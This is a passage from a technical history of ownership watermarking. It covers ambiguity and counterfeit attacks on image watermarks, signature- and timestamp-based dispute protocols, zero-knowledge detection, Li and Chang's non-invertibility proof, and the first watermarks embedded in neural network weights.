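Ramkumar and Akansu later put more weight on restricting what claimants may choose. In *Robust protocols for proving ownership of images* (2000), they attribute counterfeit attacks mainly to the freedom to choose the signature or the watermarking method. Freedom to choose the method is the more dangerous of the two, since a claimant could then bring a detector that finds his mark in anything. Craver's group had similarly warned in 1997 that without standard procedures anyone could claim any marked image. In *A robust protocol for proving ownership of multimedia content* (2004), Ramkumar and Akansu present their rules as an extension of the protocol from Craver's group and describe the pirate's task as "extremely difficult", which is a more modest claim than non-invertibility and probably a more accurate one.

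Sencar and Memon tried to lower the false-alarm rate itself. They doubted that the rates and robustness of the best existing techniques were good enough for ownership disputes, and proposed embedding several watermarks in each picture while limiting the total distortion. If the marks are independent and the detector has to find all of them, their false-alarm rates multiply, so four marks at 2⁻¹⁰ each give 2⁻⁴⁰. But each mark has to be fainter than a single mark would be, so it is easier to lose. All four must also come from the same candidate original. If Bob could choose a separate key for each mark, he could search for the keys one at a time and finish in about 4,000 tries instead of a trillion.

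The search therefore defeats a hash-derived watermark when false alarms are common enough to find. In 2004, Li and Chang offered a proof that a scheme could be secure when false alarms are extremely rare, which had been an open question.

### A detector that finds almost any watermark

In 2002 Ruizhen Liu and Tieniu Tan published a scheme "for protecting rightful ownership" in which Bob doesn't have to search at all. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into three parts. If M is the table of a picture's brightness values, then

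M = U S Vᵀ

S contains a short list of numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. U and V contain patterns of columns and rows, and each singular value determines how strongly one pair of patterns contributes to the picture. Loukhaoukha and Chouinard (2010) explain in *Security of ownership watermarking of digital images based on singular value decomposition* that slight changes to the singular values have little effect on how a picture looks, which makes these values an attractive place to hide a mark.

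Alice's watermark W is itself a table of numbers, such as a small logo. She adds a faint copy of it to S and decomposes the result again:

S + αW = U′ S′ V′ᵀ

She then publishes U S′ Vᵀ, which is her picture with slightly different singular values, and keeps S, U′ and V′ as her secret evidence. To recover the logo, the detector takes the singular values S* of the disputed picture, puts them between her two matrices, subtracts S and divides by α:

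recovered watermark = (U′ S* V′ᵀ − S) / α

The disputed picture contributes only S* to this formula. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, S* contains 256 numbers, while the recovered logo has 65,536 pixels. Nearly all the logo's detail comes from U′ and V′, which the claimant supplies.

An unmarked two-by-two picture shows the consequence. Its singular values are 100 and 40, and α is 0.1. Bob chooses a watermark with rows (0, 50) and (20, 0). He adds a tenth of it to S, which gives a matrix with rows (100, 5) and (2, 40), then decomposes that matrix and keeps the two outer matrices. When the detector combines them with the picture's own singular values, it returns a watermark with rows of roughly (−2.2, 49.8) and (19.8, 1.9). This is close to the one Bob chose, although he never altered the picture.

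In *Comments on "An SVD-based watermarking scheme for protecting rightful Ownership"*, Zhang and Li (2005) pointed out that the extracted watermark depends on the reference watermark from which the claimant made the two matrices, so it is not the embedded one. Rykaczewski (2007), in a comment with the same title, also concluded that the scheme cannot protect rightful ownership.

Deriving the watermark from a hash of the original would not protect such a scheme. When the detector finds almost any watermark, the false-alarm rate is close to 1, and Bob can expect to succeed with the first candidate he hashes. Loukhaoukha and Chouinard nevertheless proposed two countermeasures, one of them using hashes of the matrices U′ and V′, for later schemes with the same problem. *On the security of ownership watermarking of digital images* (Ling, Phan and Heng, 2011) showed that neither worked. A hash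 can reveal changes to Alice's matrices, but Bob can make his own matrices and hash those.

Variants of the scheme continued to appear, in part because singular values survive so much image processing. Ganic and Eskicioglu's version performed well in robustness tests, but an ambiguity attack defeated it in 2006. Mohammad and colleagues changed Liu and Tan's algorithm to eliminate the false detections, but according to *A Novel Block-based Watermarking Scheme Using the SVD Transform*, the new version could not withstand common processing or geometric attacks. In 2012, ten years after the original scheme, *On the Security of Digital Watermarking Scheme Based on SVD and Tiny-GA* reported a high probability of false detections in another variant.

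## Formal definitions, trusted signatures and dated claims, 2003

The designers of hash-based and cipher-based watermarks argued that attacks on their schemes would be hard, but they had no agreed measure of how often attackers might succeed or how much computing power they could use. In 2003 Adelsbach and colleagues supplied a formal definition and proved that a scheme can meet it if a trusted party signs every watermark. In the same year Adelsbach and Sadeghi worked out what a judge needs besides a watermark, and concluded that dated records should settle which claim came first.

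### What the attacker has to produce

The 2003 definition covers schemes whose detector uses the original. The detector D takes a disputed file, an alleged original, a watermark, a key and any public information it needs, and returns true or false. An ambiguity attack is a program that receives only the disputed file P and the public information. It succeeds if it outputs a watermark W, a key K and an original O for which

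D(P, O, W, K, public information) = true

The program may use random numbers, so it succeeds with some probability ε. A scheme is secure if ε is negligible for every program that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. Negligible means that as n grows, ε eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n, as 2⁻ⁿ does. Requiring ε to be zero would be too strict, since Bob could always guess correctly by luck. A negligible probability also stays negligible if he repeats the attack a polynomial number of times.

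The hash schemes fail this standard whenever a longer key leaves the detector's false-alarm rate, and so the length of Bob's search, unchanged.

Craver's group had defined invertibility through the embedding step, but the 2003 definition depends only on whether the detector accepts Bob's evidence, an approach Adelsbach and colleagues consider "more practical and realistic". This brings it closer to quasi-invertibility. It also drops the condition that the counterfeit must look like the published picture, so even a blank page would count unless the detector rejected it. Both changes make Bob's task easier, so a scheme that is secure under the new definition resists more attacks. The inversion attack becomes a special case in which the disputed file already carries someone else's watermark.

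### Watermarks that need a signature

The construction divides all possible watermarks into valid and invalid ones, and the judge accepts a watermark only if it is both detectable and valid. Validity depends on a digital signature. A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Under the usual security standard for signatures, an attacker who obtains signatures on many messages of their choice must still be unable to sign a new one.

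Before publishing, Alice sends the trusted party her original O, a string ID that names her, and her watermarking key K. In the version that Adelsbach and colleagues recommend, the party signs all three together, and her watermark is

W = ID ‖ signature(O ‖ ID ‖ K)

where ‖ means that one string follows another. She embeds W in the picture. In a dispute she hands over O, W and K, and the judge runs the detector and then checks the signature against the original, name and key that she has presented.

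Bob can still make up patterns that the detector finds, but he can't make them valid because, unlike running a hash function, signing requires a secret that only the trusted party has.

Another version uses two signatures, one on O and one on ID and K, which makes the watermark longer. Once Alice has disclosed her watermark in a dispute, Bob can combine her signature on O with the signature on his own name and key from one of his own pictures. This gives him a valid watermark that claims her original for him, though the detector would still have to find it in the disputed picture.

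### Turning an attack into a forged signature

The security proof is a reduction that turns any successful ambiguity attack into a program that forges signatures, so the attack is infeasible if forging is.

If Bob has an attack program that succeeds with probability ε, a forger can use it to forge the trusted party's signature with the same probability. The forger runs the program on a random file and the trusted party's public key. If the program succeeds, it returns a watermark, a key and an original that the detector accepts. The detector accepts only valid signatures, so the watermark must contain one. The forger copies it out and presents it as a signature on O ‖ ID ‖ K. This is a forgery because the forger never asked the trusted party to sign anything. The forgery takes only slightly longer than Bob's attack.

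A similar argument applies to the copy attack. The forger obtains one signature, uses it to mark a random file, and runs the copy program to move the mark to a second file. The copied mark is valid there only if its signature is valid with the second file as the original, but the trusted party never signed that file.

The forger starts from a random string of bits, but Bob would start from a picture that Alice has marked. Li and Chang later changed the definition so that every attacked work contains a valid watermark. The reduction probably still works after this change. The forger could obtain one signature in Alice's name, mark a picture with it and give that picture to Bob's program. As long as Bob claims the picture under his own name, the signature he produces covers a new message.

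The argument relies only on the detector checking signatures, so it would hold even if the part that looks for the watermark reported every watermark as present. The signature provides all the protection, and with such a detector Bob would need only one signature from the trusted party to defeat the scheme.

### When Bob asks for signatures too

The theorem applies to attackers who never contact the trusted party, whom Adelsbach and colleagues call passive. They concede that this restriction is unrealistic in a dispute. Bob may own other pictures that he is entitled to have signed, and the trusted party can't tell an author from an attacker. He can therefore repeat the false-alarm search by submitting altered copies of Alice's published picture as his originals, making a request to the trusted party for each copy instead of computing a hash.

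The requests at least slow the attacker down, and the party could charge for them. If each signature cost $45, the same as a deposit at the Copyright Office, the attacker would pay about $46,000 on average at a false-alarm rate of 2⁻¹⁰, and about $45 million at a rate of one in a million. But Alice would have to pay the same fee for every picture. Li and Chang leave open how this approach would handle attackers who probe the system.

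Adelsbach and colleagues prove a second theorem for an attacker who may request signatures, provided that his final watermark contains no signature on anything he submitted. The theorem therefore does not cover the search just described, which is the attack Bob would be most likely to use. They leave open whether any construction could withstand unlimited signature requests regardless of the underlying detector.

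They suggest that the trusted party keep a database and refuse to sign anything that looks like an earlier submission. If Alice has registered her picture, the party will reject Bob's first altered copy. This should stop the search if the party can reliably recognise altered copies. But the database then records who submitted the picture first, so a judge could decide the case from that entry without looking at the watermark's signature.

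Secure signatures can also be too long to embed. Adelsbach and colleagues put them at several thousand bits, while some watermarking methods can hide only a few bits robustly. They mention a scheme with shorter signatures but say its security is not well understood. The limit may matter less for a detector that only confirms a watermark the claimant specifies. Alice could use the signature to seed a random pattern and embed that instead, and the reduction would still work.

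Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, credit the 2003 work with formalising copy and ambiguity attacks, but warn that proving security against one such attack at a time leads to an "arms race". Their own definition compares a scheme with an ideal detector that keeps a list of every marked work, and it lets the attacker request both markings and detections. They also reduce the role of the trusted party, which registers an encrypted copy of each original, signs the entry and publishes the list daily, so the detector has to contact it only about entries newer than the latest list. However, they leave out attacks in which the attacker chooses the key, so their result doesn't settle Alice's ownership dispute with Bob, who always brings his own key.

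### How a judge decides who came first

Adelsbach and Sadeghi begin by defining authorship. Alice is the author of a disputed picture if she created an original, the disputed picture is similar to it, and nobody had earlier created another work similar to the disputed picture.

The last condition is necessary because similarity isn't always symmetric. Anyone can derive a rough map from a detailed one, but not the reverse. Two people's originals may therefore both resemble a third file without resembling each other, and the definition awards that file to whoever created an original first. Copyright law generally allows two people who independently make similar works to each own theirs. Adelsbach and Sadeghi accept that the later author might prove independence, but they leave this out because an automatic procedure couldn't handle it.

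Before she publishes a picture, Alice has to choose a random watermark and key, mark the picture, and ask a timestamping service to date her evidence. If a dispute arises, the judge uses the detector to test whether the picture is related to each claimant's original. If neither claimant passes, the dispute stays unresolved. If one passes, that claimant wins. If both pass, the judge compares the timestamps and finds for the claimant with the older one.

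The watermark only links the disputed picture to a particular original, and the timestamp shows which original came first. Bob's counterfeit can pass the watermark test, but its date will be later than the true original's. Adelsbach and Sadeghi conclude that the watermarking scheme no longer has to be non-invertible. They prefer to rely on timestamps because cryptographers have analysed the security of timestamps more thoroughly than that of non-invertible watermarks.

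The service they recommend, which Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed in 1991, links each timestamp to others, which makes it hard for the service to insert a false date later. Such a timestamp is good evidence that a file existed by a certain date. A timestamp can also cover a commitment, which is a sealed record that only someone with the opening information can reveal. In that case, it also suggests that whoever opens the commitment had the file by that date.

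A timestamp is much weaker evidence of creation. If Bob gets a leaked copy of Alice's picture and has it timestamped before she does, his earlier stamp will be just as genuine as hers. He could also get the first timestamp on an old picture that nobody has registered. The Swiss collecting society ProLitteris runs a modern service of this kind, which seals and deposits files and verifies the identity of the person who stores them, who need not be the person who made them.

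Adelsbach and Sadeghi list some better evidence of creation. A tamper-resistant camera could sign each photograph as the photographer takes it, and a drawing program could record every instruction from the empty page to the finished work. A claimant could also produce source files. Even a signed photograph isn't conclusive, since Bob could photograph a print of Alice's picture. Most schemes require only proof that the claimant knows of an original that passes the other tests.

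### A winner who is not the author

Suppose Bob and Carol each copy a picture that Alice made, get the copy timestamped, and claim to be the author. Bob's timestamp is one day earlier, so the judge rules for him. Alice doesn't know about the dispute, and the judge can't find her watermark without her key.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this the conclusiveness problem. The schemes they reviewed guarantee that the true author wins if she takes part and has prepared her evidence properly, but not that whoever wins is the author. Carol can therefore refuse to pay Bob compensation on the grounds that he may be a cheat too.

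One remedy is to identify every possible author before deciding the case. Adelsbach and Sadeghi suggested that the judge publish a detection key from which each author can generate a secret embedding key. Authors would embed their names in their works, and the judge could then read all the names in a disputed file and summon everyone named. The method needs a watermark that nobody can remove, even with the public key. They knew of only one scheme that let authors generate keys in this way, and its robustness was limited. It also could only detect a name the judge already had in mind, while the remedy requires reading names from the file.

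A simpler approach would be for the judge to refuse to decide whenever a third name appears, but then anyone could block a case by embedding an extra name. Neither approach would help an author who never embedded a name.

The other remedy is a registration centre. A patent for this approach, *Method and system for proving ownership of digital data*, requires copyright holders to register their works before distributing them, and extends ownership to similar works. Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001), in *Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection and Proof of Ownership*, propose that Alice send her signed original to the centre, which rejects it if it resembles a work already registered. Otherwise the centre makes a watermark, embeds it and issues a certificate in her name.

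Alice can use this certificate to prove her claim directly to a buyer, without waiting for a rival to appear. A buyer usually wants to know whether the seller owns the picture, which a dispute between two claimants doesn't establish. But the centre treats whoever registered the picture first as its owner, so Bob can still claim it if he obtains the picture and registers it before Alice does.

### Proving a watermark without disclosing it

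All these procedures normally require Alice to disclose her watermark and key, and often her original, so that the judge can run the detector. A dishonest judge could use them to erase the mark, and she might then be unable to prove an honest claim to copies without it. Craver warned in *Zero Knowledge Watermark Detection* that revealing a watermark to prove ownership may enable later theft.

Craver's solution uses the inversion attack. Alice hides her real watermark in a long list of false ones, calculated to be detectable in the same picture. The judge detects them all, and Alice proves that she knows a secret behind at least one of them without saying which. Adelsbach and Sadeghi object that the list must be so long that nobody could remove every watermark on it without ruining the picture. The list also reveals something about the real watermark, and they cannot see what would stop a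 cheat from making false watermarks whose secrets he knows.

They proposed a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces the judge that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alice first gives the judge a commitment to each number in her watermark. The commitments hide the numbers and prevent her from changing them later. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, so the judge can do some arithmetic without seeing the numbers.

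Suppose her watermark consists of the numbers 2 and −1, and the matching frequency components of the disputed picture are 5 and 3. The detector needs the sum 5 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 7. The judge raises the first commitment to the fifth power and the second to the third power, then multiplies the results to get a commitment to 7 without knowing the hidden number.

The spread-spectrum detector divides this sum by the length of the picture's own sequence, here √(25 + 9) = √34, and compares the result with a threshold δ. To avoid the square root, the protocol squares both sides and checks whether

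7² − 34δ² ≥ 0

If δ is 1, the left side is 15. Alice sends a commitment to 49 and proves that it contains the square of the hidden sum. The judge can work out 34δ² from the picture and subtract it from the hidden 49 by dividing commitments. Alice then proves that the remaining hidden number is not negative, so the judge learns that the watermark passes but not by how much.

In a version for a detector that uses the original, Alice also commits to the original's components. Her certificate needs this version because with a blind detector she could embed the certified watermark in anyone's picture and use the certificate to claim the picture.

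Squaring lets a sum of −7 pass as easily as 7, and the 2001 protocols did not check the sign. Adelsbach, Rohe and Sadeghi (2005), in *Non-interactive Watermark Detection for a Correlation-Based Watermarking Scheme*, added a proof that the sum is not negative and timed the whole procedure. On one Athlon 1200 desktop PC, a proof for a watermark of 1,000 numbers took 9 minutes and 9 seconds and required about 1.4 megabytes of data after compression. A watermark of 100 numbers took 58 seconds. These times exclude a one-off preparation of 4 minutes and 20 seconds. The procedure would be far too slow for searching the web for copies, but acceptable in a court case.

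The idea has since been applied to AI-generated text, where a public watermark test lets anyone check a text but also exposes how the detection works. Nethermind's *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge framework for watermarks in language model output.

*Efficient Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection with Improved Robustness to Sensitivity Attacks* points out that earlier zero-knowledge detectors all relied on a simple correlation, so even when the watermark is hidden, an attacker can learn from their yes-or-no answers which changes weaken it. Alice can limit the number of answers, however, because she has to take part in each proof.

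Keeping a watermark secret can also help a dishonest claimant. The spread-spectrum detector does not adjust for the size of the watermark's numbers, so multiplying them all by 100 multiplies the score by 100. An unrelated watermark normally scores between −3 and 3, about as often above zero as below. If Bob enlarged one in this way, it would pass a threshold of 6 nearly half the time, and the judge could not see the oversized numbers. He could also have the watermark dated before Alice made her picture. The 2001 paper warns that a judge may need to verify properties of the hidden watermark, through further zero-knowledge proofs or certification by a trusted party. In the paper's ownership protocol, the registration centre chooses the watermark. A buyer can check Alice's proof without contacting the centre, but still has to trust that the centre made the watermark correctly.

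## Proofs without a trusted party, 2004–2009

Signed watermarks resist ambiguity attacks only if a trusted party handles every picture before its owner publishes it. Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Sadeghi (2004), in *On the Insecurity of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes for Dispute Resolving*, found that most proposed schemes without such a party either had no satisfactory security proof or relied on a flawed one. Li and Chang thought the research seemed to be heading towards the conclusion that no stand-alone non-invertible scheme exists, but they argued that one could exist if false alarms were rare enough.

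### Making valid watermarks rare

In Li and Chang's scheme, a watermark is a sequence of n numbers, each +1 or −1, one for each sample of the work (in a picture, a sample could be a pixel value). The judge accepts only sequences that a standard generator produces from a key of m bits, so at most 2ᵐ of the 2ⁿ possible sequences are valid. Li and Chang set m to √n. For a picture with a million samples, the key has 1,000 bits, and at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences are valid.

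The generator has to be cryptographically secure, meaning that no efficient test can tell its output from coin tosses. Li and Chang use one that Blum, Blum and Shub published in 1986. It uses a number N, the product of two large primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Starting from a seed, the generator repeatedly squares the current number, keeps the remainder after division by N, and records whether that remainder is odd or even.

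In a toy version with N = 11 × 19 = 209 and a seed of 9, repeated squaring modulo N produces 9, 81, 82, 36, 42, 92, 104 and 157. Writing +1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones gives the watermark + + − − − − − +. 209 is easy to factor, but if N has hundreds of digits and factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the output from random signs.

Embedding and detection follow the simple additive method, with k = 1/100 and the samples scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The detector adds up the products instead of averaging them, and reports the watermark as present if the sum is at least n/200. Alice's watermark should score about n/100, twice the threshold. To prove her claim, she reveals her key and watermark, and the judge checks that the key produces the watermark.

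Li and Chang's result shows that a scheme can be non-invertible even when neither the key nor the watermark depends on Alice's picture. Researchers had commonly believed that a non-invertible scheme had to derive the watermark from the original, as the hash-based schemes did, so that Bob would have to break a one-way function. The result requires a blind detector, because with informed detection Bob could use any valid watermark in Craver's subtraction.

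Because the rule does not depend on the picture, a watermark that is valid in one picture is valid in all of them. The rule therefore does not stop someone from copying Alice's mark into a picture she has never seen. A signature that covers the original prevents this.

Revealing the key creates another risk. The key doesn't identify Alice, so anyone who learns it in one dispute could present it as his own in the next. Li and Chang suggest that she prove in zero knowledge that she knows a suitable key, which they consider easier with their generator than with a hash function. They developed the idea in *Zero-knowledge watermark detection resistant to ambiguity attacks* (2006). Si, Lin and Chen (2026) report that blind schemes still usually require the owner to disclose the seed and the positions of the watermark, and they offer a zero-knowledge proof that avoids this for one kind of image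 watermark.

### Turning an attacker into a test of randomness

The security proof shows that a successful ambiguity attack would break the generator. Suppose Bob has an efficient program that takes a picture carrying a valid watermark and, with a probability that is not negligible, finds a key whose watermark the detector reports in that picture. It need not be Alice's key. Someone who wants to know whether a sequence W came from the generator or from coin tosses can use Bob's program as follows:

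1. Draw a random picture and embed W in it.
2. Run Bob's program on the marked picture.
3. If the program finds a valid watermark, answer "generator". Otherwise answer "coin tosses".

If W came from the generator, the marked picture is the kind that Bob's program attacks. If the program succeeds, say, one time in a hundred, the tester outputs "generator" in 1 percent of these cases. If W came from coin tosses, the picture almost certainly contains no valid watermark for any program to find, so the tester almost never outputs "generator". The tester can therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. A secure generator rules out such a test, so Bob's program cannot exist.

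The second case depends on valid watermarks being rare. If pictures often contained one by accident, Bob's program might find it, and the tester could output "generator" equally often in both cases. Li and Chang therefore have to show that a picture is unlikely to contain any of the valid watermarks by accident. They can calculate this probability because they limit the valid watermarks to a known number, whereas Ratakonda and colleagues' second requirement covered every conceivable watermark.

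The rarity of valid watermarks also explains why Li and Chang changed the 2003 definition of an attack. On randomly chosen pictures, a program that always reported "no valid watermark" would nearly always be right, so it would count as a successful attacker. Li and Chang avoided this by giving the attacker only pictures that Alice has marked with a valid watermark.

Like much of cryptography, the proof depends on an unproved assumption about what computers can't do efficiently. It also makes an assumption common in watermarking theory, that the samples of a picture are independent draws from a normal distribution, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar.

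### Why the proof needs three billion samples

The proof shows that Bob's chance of success becomes negligible as n grows, but not how large n has to be, which can be determined from Li and Chang's parameters.

The score of an unrelated watermark averages 0, with a standard deviation of about √n. The threshold of n/200 is therefore √n/200 standard deviations above the average. A normally distributed score exceeds its average by C standard deviations with a probability below exp(−C²/2), so for any one valid watermark

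false-alarm rate < exp(−n/80,000)

There are up to 2^√n valid watermarks. The probability that at least one of them passes by accident can't be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities:

probability of any accidental match < 2^√n × exp(−n/80,000)

For large n the second factor outweighs the first, because n grows faster than √n. For small n the first factor outweighs the second, and the limit is above 1, so it does not constrain a probability. The limit falls below 1 only when n/80,000 is greater than √n × ln 2. This means √n must exceed 80,000 × 0.693, or about 55,452, so n must exceed 3.07 billion. *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization-based watermarking* (Kang, Shi and Huang, 2006) reports the same minimum length. A 12-megapixel photograph has 12 million brightness values, so Alice would need about 256 such photographs to hold one watermark.

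The normal distribution also gives the results for pictures of more ordinary size:

| Samples | Key length | Chance that one unrelated watermark passes | Valid watermarks expected by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 (512 × 512) | 512 bits | 1 in 190 | about 2⁵⁰⁴ |
| 1 million | 1,000 bits | 1 in 3.5 million | about 2⁹⁷⁸ |
| 12 million | 3,464 bits | 1 in 2²²² | about 2³²⁴² |
| 3.07 billion | 55,452 bits | less than 1 in 2⁵⁵⁴⁵² | fewer than 1 |

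With these parameters the 512-by-512 picture has no protection, since Bob should find a valid watermark after trying about 190 keys. The picture with a million samples would take him about an hour at 1,000 keys a second.

The 12-megapixel photograph, by contrast, contains an enormous number of accidental valid watermarks, so the proof fails. But only one key in 2²²² leads to one, so a random search would fail too. This is enough for Alice, who only needs accidental watermarks to be impossible to find, even though the proof requires that none exist. Li and Chang suspected that their proof required more than was necessary. They thought the scheme would probably remain secure even with a key half as long as the watermark, and left the search for a suitable proof to others.

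A stronger mark would need far fewer samples, because the minimum n is proportional to 1/k⁴. Raising k from 1/100 to 1/10 reduces the minimum to about 307,000 samples, slightly more than a 512-by-512 picture contains. But if a picture's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, each pixel would change by 5 levels instead of half a level, which people might notice in a clear sky.

Shortening the key is less costly. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2009), in *Non-ambiguity of blind watermarking*, write the threshold as a × n and give the condition

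n ≥ 1.39 × m/a²

Li and Chang's threshold corresponds to a = 1/200. With m fixed at 128 bits instead of growing with the picture, the condition requires about 7.1 million samples, which a 12-megapixel photograph can supply. The probability that the full photograph contains any valid watermark by accident would be below one in 10²⁶. Alice would need a different generator, because anyone can factor a 128-bit N. She could use a modern cipher, since 128 bits is a normal key length for these ciphers and they can generate pseudo-random sequences. The three-billion-sample requirement therefore comes mostly from letting the key grow as √n.

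### Watermarks of about a thousand numbers

Kang, Shi and Huang shortened the watermark much further by switching to quantization-based watermarking, in which Alice rounds each sample to a value that represents the required sign. Suppose the allowed values are multiples of 10, with even multiples standing for −1 and odd multiples for +1. A sample of 47 becomes 40 to carry −1 or 50 to carry +1. The detector rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 10 and reads off the sign.

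In the additive scheme, the original picture acts as noise, and detecting Alice's faint mark against it takes millions of samples. With quantization, the detector reads an undamaged mark correctly at every position, while an unrelated sequence matches at only about half of them, so the judge can require a much closer match. If the judge requires agreement at three quarters of the positions, then a = 1/2, and the 2009 condition is met with only about 712 samples for a 128-bit key.

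Kang and colleagues proposed a scheme with a watermark of 1,024 numbers. Li and Chang's rule would limit its key to √1,024 = 32 bits, and a computer testing 1,000 keys a second could try them all in about 50 days. Kang and colleagues instead let the key length grow in proportion to the watermark's length. A key one eighth as long as the watermark, for instance, would have 128 bits.

They also extended their framework to spread-spectrum detectors that use the original. Such a scheme would still need rules to prevent Bob from supplying a false original, because otherwise he could make the detector accept any valid watermark.

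A strict threshold makes it easier for damage to hide Alice's mark. With a spacing of 10, shifting a sample by more than 5 can change its sign, and a judge who requires three-quarters of the signs to match will reject her claim if more than a quarter change. The 2009 analysis treats the marked picture as a noisy copy of the generator's output and shows that a suitable threshold and length can make both Bob's chance of success and the chance of missing Alice's mark negligible. The result covers quantization and blind spread-spectrum schemes.

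How well this holds in practice depends on the noise. Hopper and colleagues cite Moulin and Wang's proof that quantization protects well against an attacker who disturbs each sample separately, when the picture's samples follow a normal distribution. They describe these as "toy" circumstances, which do not include an attacker who shifts or rotates the picture.

In their survey, Li and Memon call Li and Chang's security proof sound, but in 2007 they thought it was not straightforward to adapt to quantization. They also found it hard to tell from the proof what would happen if someone replaced the generator with another one-way function. In a separate paper, *Practical Security of Non-Invertible Watermarking Schemes* (2007), they studied exact security for particular parameters rather than security in the limit. They used a slightly weaker definition, which they considered reasonable in practice,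 to work out requirements that designers could apply.

### Several marks and a random selection

In *Watermarking and ownership problem* (2005), Sencar and Memon proposed lowering the false-alarm rate by embedding several watermarks within a fixed limit on distortion. *Combatting ambiguity attacks via selective detection of embedded watermarks* (2007) added random selection, so that the detector tests only some of the marks and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

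This interferes with Bob's search for a false alarm, because he has to run the judge's exact test in private. In a simplified case, every claimant presents 20 marks derived from one original, an unrelated mark passes one time in ten, and the judge tests six marks and requires all six to pass. If the judge always tests the same six, one candidate in a million will pass, and Bob can keep trying candidates until he finds one that is certain to succeed in court.

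If the judge draws the six marks at the hearing, Bob has to bring a candidate that will pass for as many selections as possible. After a million tries, he could expect at best a candidate with about ten or eleven passing marks. The chance that all six selected marks are among them is about one in 84 with eleven passing marks, and about one in 185 with ten. The million tries no longer guarantee success, and he can't keep returning to court until he gets a selection that his candidate passes.

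The same draw can also make an honest owner fail. If compression hides two of Alice's 20 marks, all six marks the judge draws will be among the surviving 18 only 48 percent of the time. Making each mark stronger would help, but the limit on total distortion prevents that. A practical rule would probably have to tolerate some missing marks, which would also make Bob's task easier.

Sencar and Memon compared their method with a single additive watermark under various conditions and calculated the reduction in false alarms numerically. In *A new approach to countering ambiguity attacks*, Sencar, Li and Memon (2007) then combined the random selection with an adapted version of Li and Chang's proof. They used a modified definition of security that they considered more realistic, and derived the level of protection achievable with typical parameters. The two approaches complement each other because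 the proof needs a very low false-alarm rate, which using several marks can achieve.

### Protection against more than ambiguity attacks

A detector that never reported a watermark would defeat every ambiguity and copy attack, but Alice could never use it to prove ownership. Hopper and colleagues' comparison with an ideal detector therefore covers removal as well as forging.

They describe their definition as a game between a film studio and a hacker. The hacker can give the studio films to mark and can test any film on a player that contains the detector. The studio also releases marked films of its own choosing. The hacker wins by producing a film that resembles one of the studio's own releases but tests as unmarked, or a film that tests as marked but resembles nothing the studio has marked. A scheme is a "strong" watermark if no hacker with limited time has more than a tiny chance of winning.

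The studio's own films are necessary because the hacker could otherwise win easily by making a film, having the studio mark it, and then testing the unmarked original. An ideal detector that recognised everything similar to a marked film would report a watermark in the original, while a real one would not. The definition therefore requires the detector to recognise altered copies of a film only if the hacker has never had the unmarked version.

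Hopper and colleagues prove that a strong watermark resists both copy and ambiguity attacks. But in their version of an ambiguity attack, the attacker starts with an unmarked object and must find a similar one that the detector accepts under the studio's secret key. Since Bob uses his own key, their theorem doesn't replace Li and Chang's.

They also prove that a watermark nobody can remove can still be forgeable. They take any such scheme, attach a separate label to each marked object, and have the detector read the label whenever it finds no embedded message. Removing the message is as hard as before, but anyone can forge a watermark by copying the label to an unmarked object.

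Using multiple marks creates a similar conflict. Requiring all of them to be present makes insertion attacks harder and removal attacks easier, while accepting any one of them does the opposite. Hopper and colleagues alternate the two rules in layers, which makes both attacks less likely to succeed.

They consider a weak scheme in which attackers can remove a mark 90 percent of the time and insert one 1 percent of the time. Embedding 20 marks and accepting any of them cuts the removal rate to about 12 percent but raises the insertion rate to as much as 20 percent. Alternating layers then reduce both rates, though each layer needs four times as many marks. Getting both below one in a million would take six layers and 81,920 marks. The method works only if a picture still looks much the same with all those marks embedded, so it is more useful in theory than in practice.

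Hopper and colleagues show that a good strong watermark is impossible for random strings of bits. If marking can change up to three bits, for example, some attacker succeeds at least one time in 16, because a marked string looks no different from an unmarked one. They also construct an artificial setting in which strong watermarks exist, so no general argument can rule them out for every kind of object. They leave open whether anyone could build one from standard cryptographic assumptions, even for a contrived kind of object.

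Li and Memon object that the definition gives designers little guidance. It assumes a measure of how similar two objects are, but the hardest part in practice is finding one that matches human perception and allows for every acceptable kind of damage. They also doubt that real schemes could make it hard to find other objects close to a marked one, as the positive results seem to require. Access to a detector is a serious threat in itself. In the public contest Break Our Watermarking System, attackers who could query the detector removed the watermark without much difficulty, even without knowing how the organisers had embedded it.

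## Forged watermarks in trained neural networks, 2017–2021

In 2017 four researchers in Japan applied watermarking to trained neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as "cat". The calculation contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them little by little to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Training a large network can take weeks on expensive hardware, but anyone who gets the file of weights can copy it in moments. Alice therefore has much the same reason to protect a network as she has to protect a picture.

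Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described their work as the first attempt to mark a network. They took their requirements from the literature on images, including Hartung and Kutter's survey, and changed two of them. The mark must preserve the network's performance instead of a picture's appearance. The removal attacks it must survive are fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and compression of the weights, instead of cropping and filtering. Like the early papers on pictures, the 2017 paper concentrated on keeping the mark in place and gave no rule for a dispute between two claimants.

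### A bit string in the weights

Alice chooses one layer of the network, which contains a set of small filters that scan the picture. Reordering the filters need not affect the network's answers, so she averages each weight over all the filters. In the layer that Uchida and colleagues used most, this leaves 576 averages. Her key is a secret matrix, X, with 256 rows of 576 random numbers. To read a bit, the detector multiplies the averages w by the numbers in one row and adds up the products:

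sum for bit j = Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ

The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. This is the correlation detector from image watermarking, used once for each bit.

She embeds the string during training by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the task + 0.01 × watermark loss

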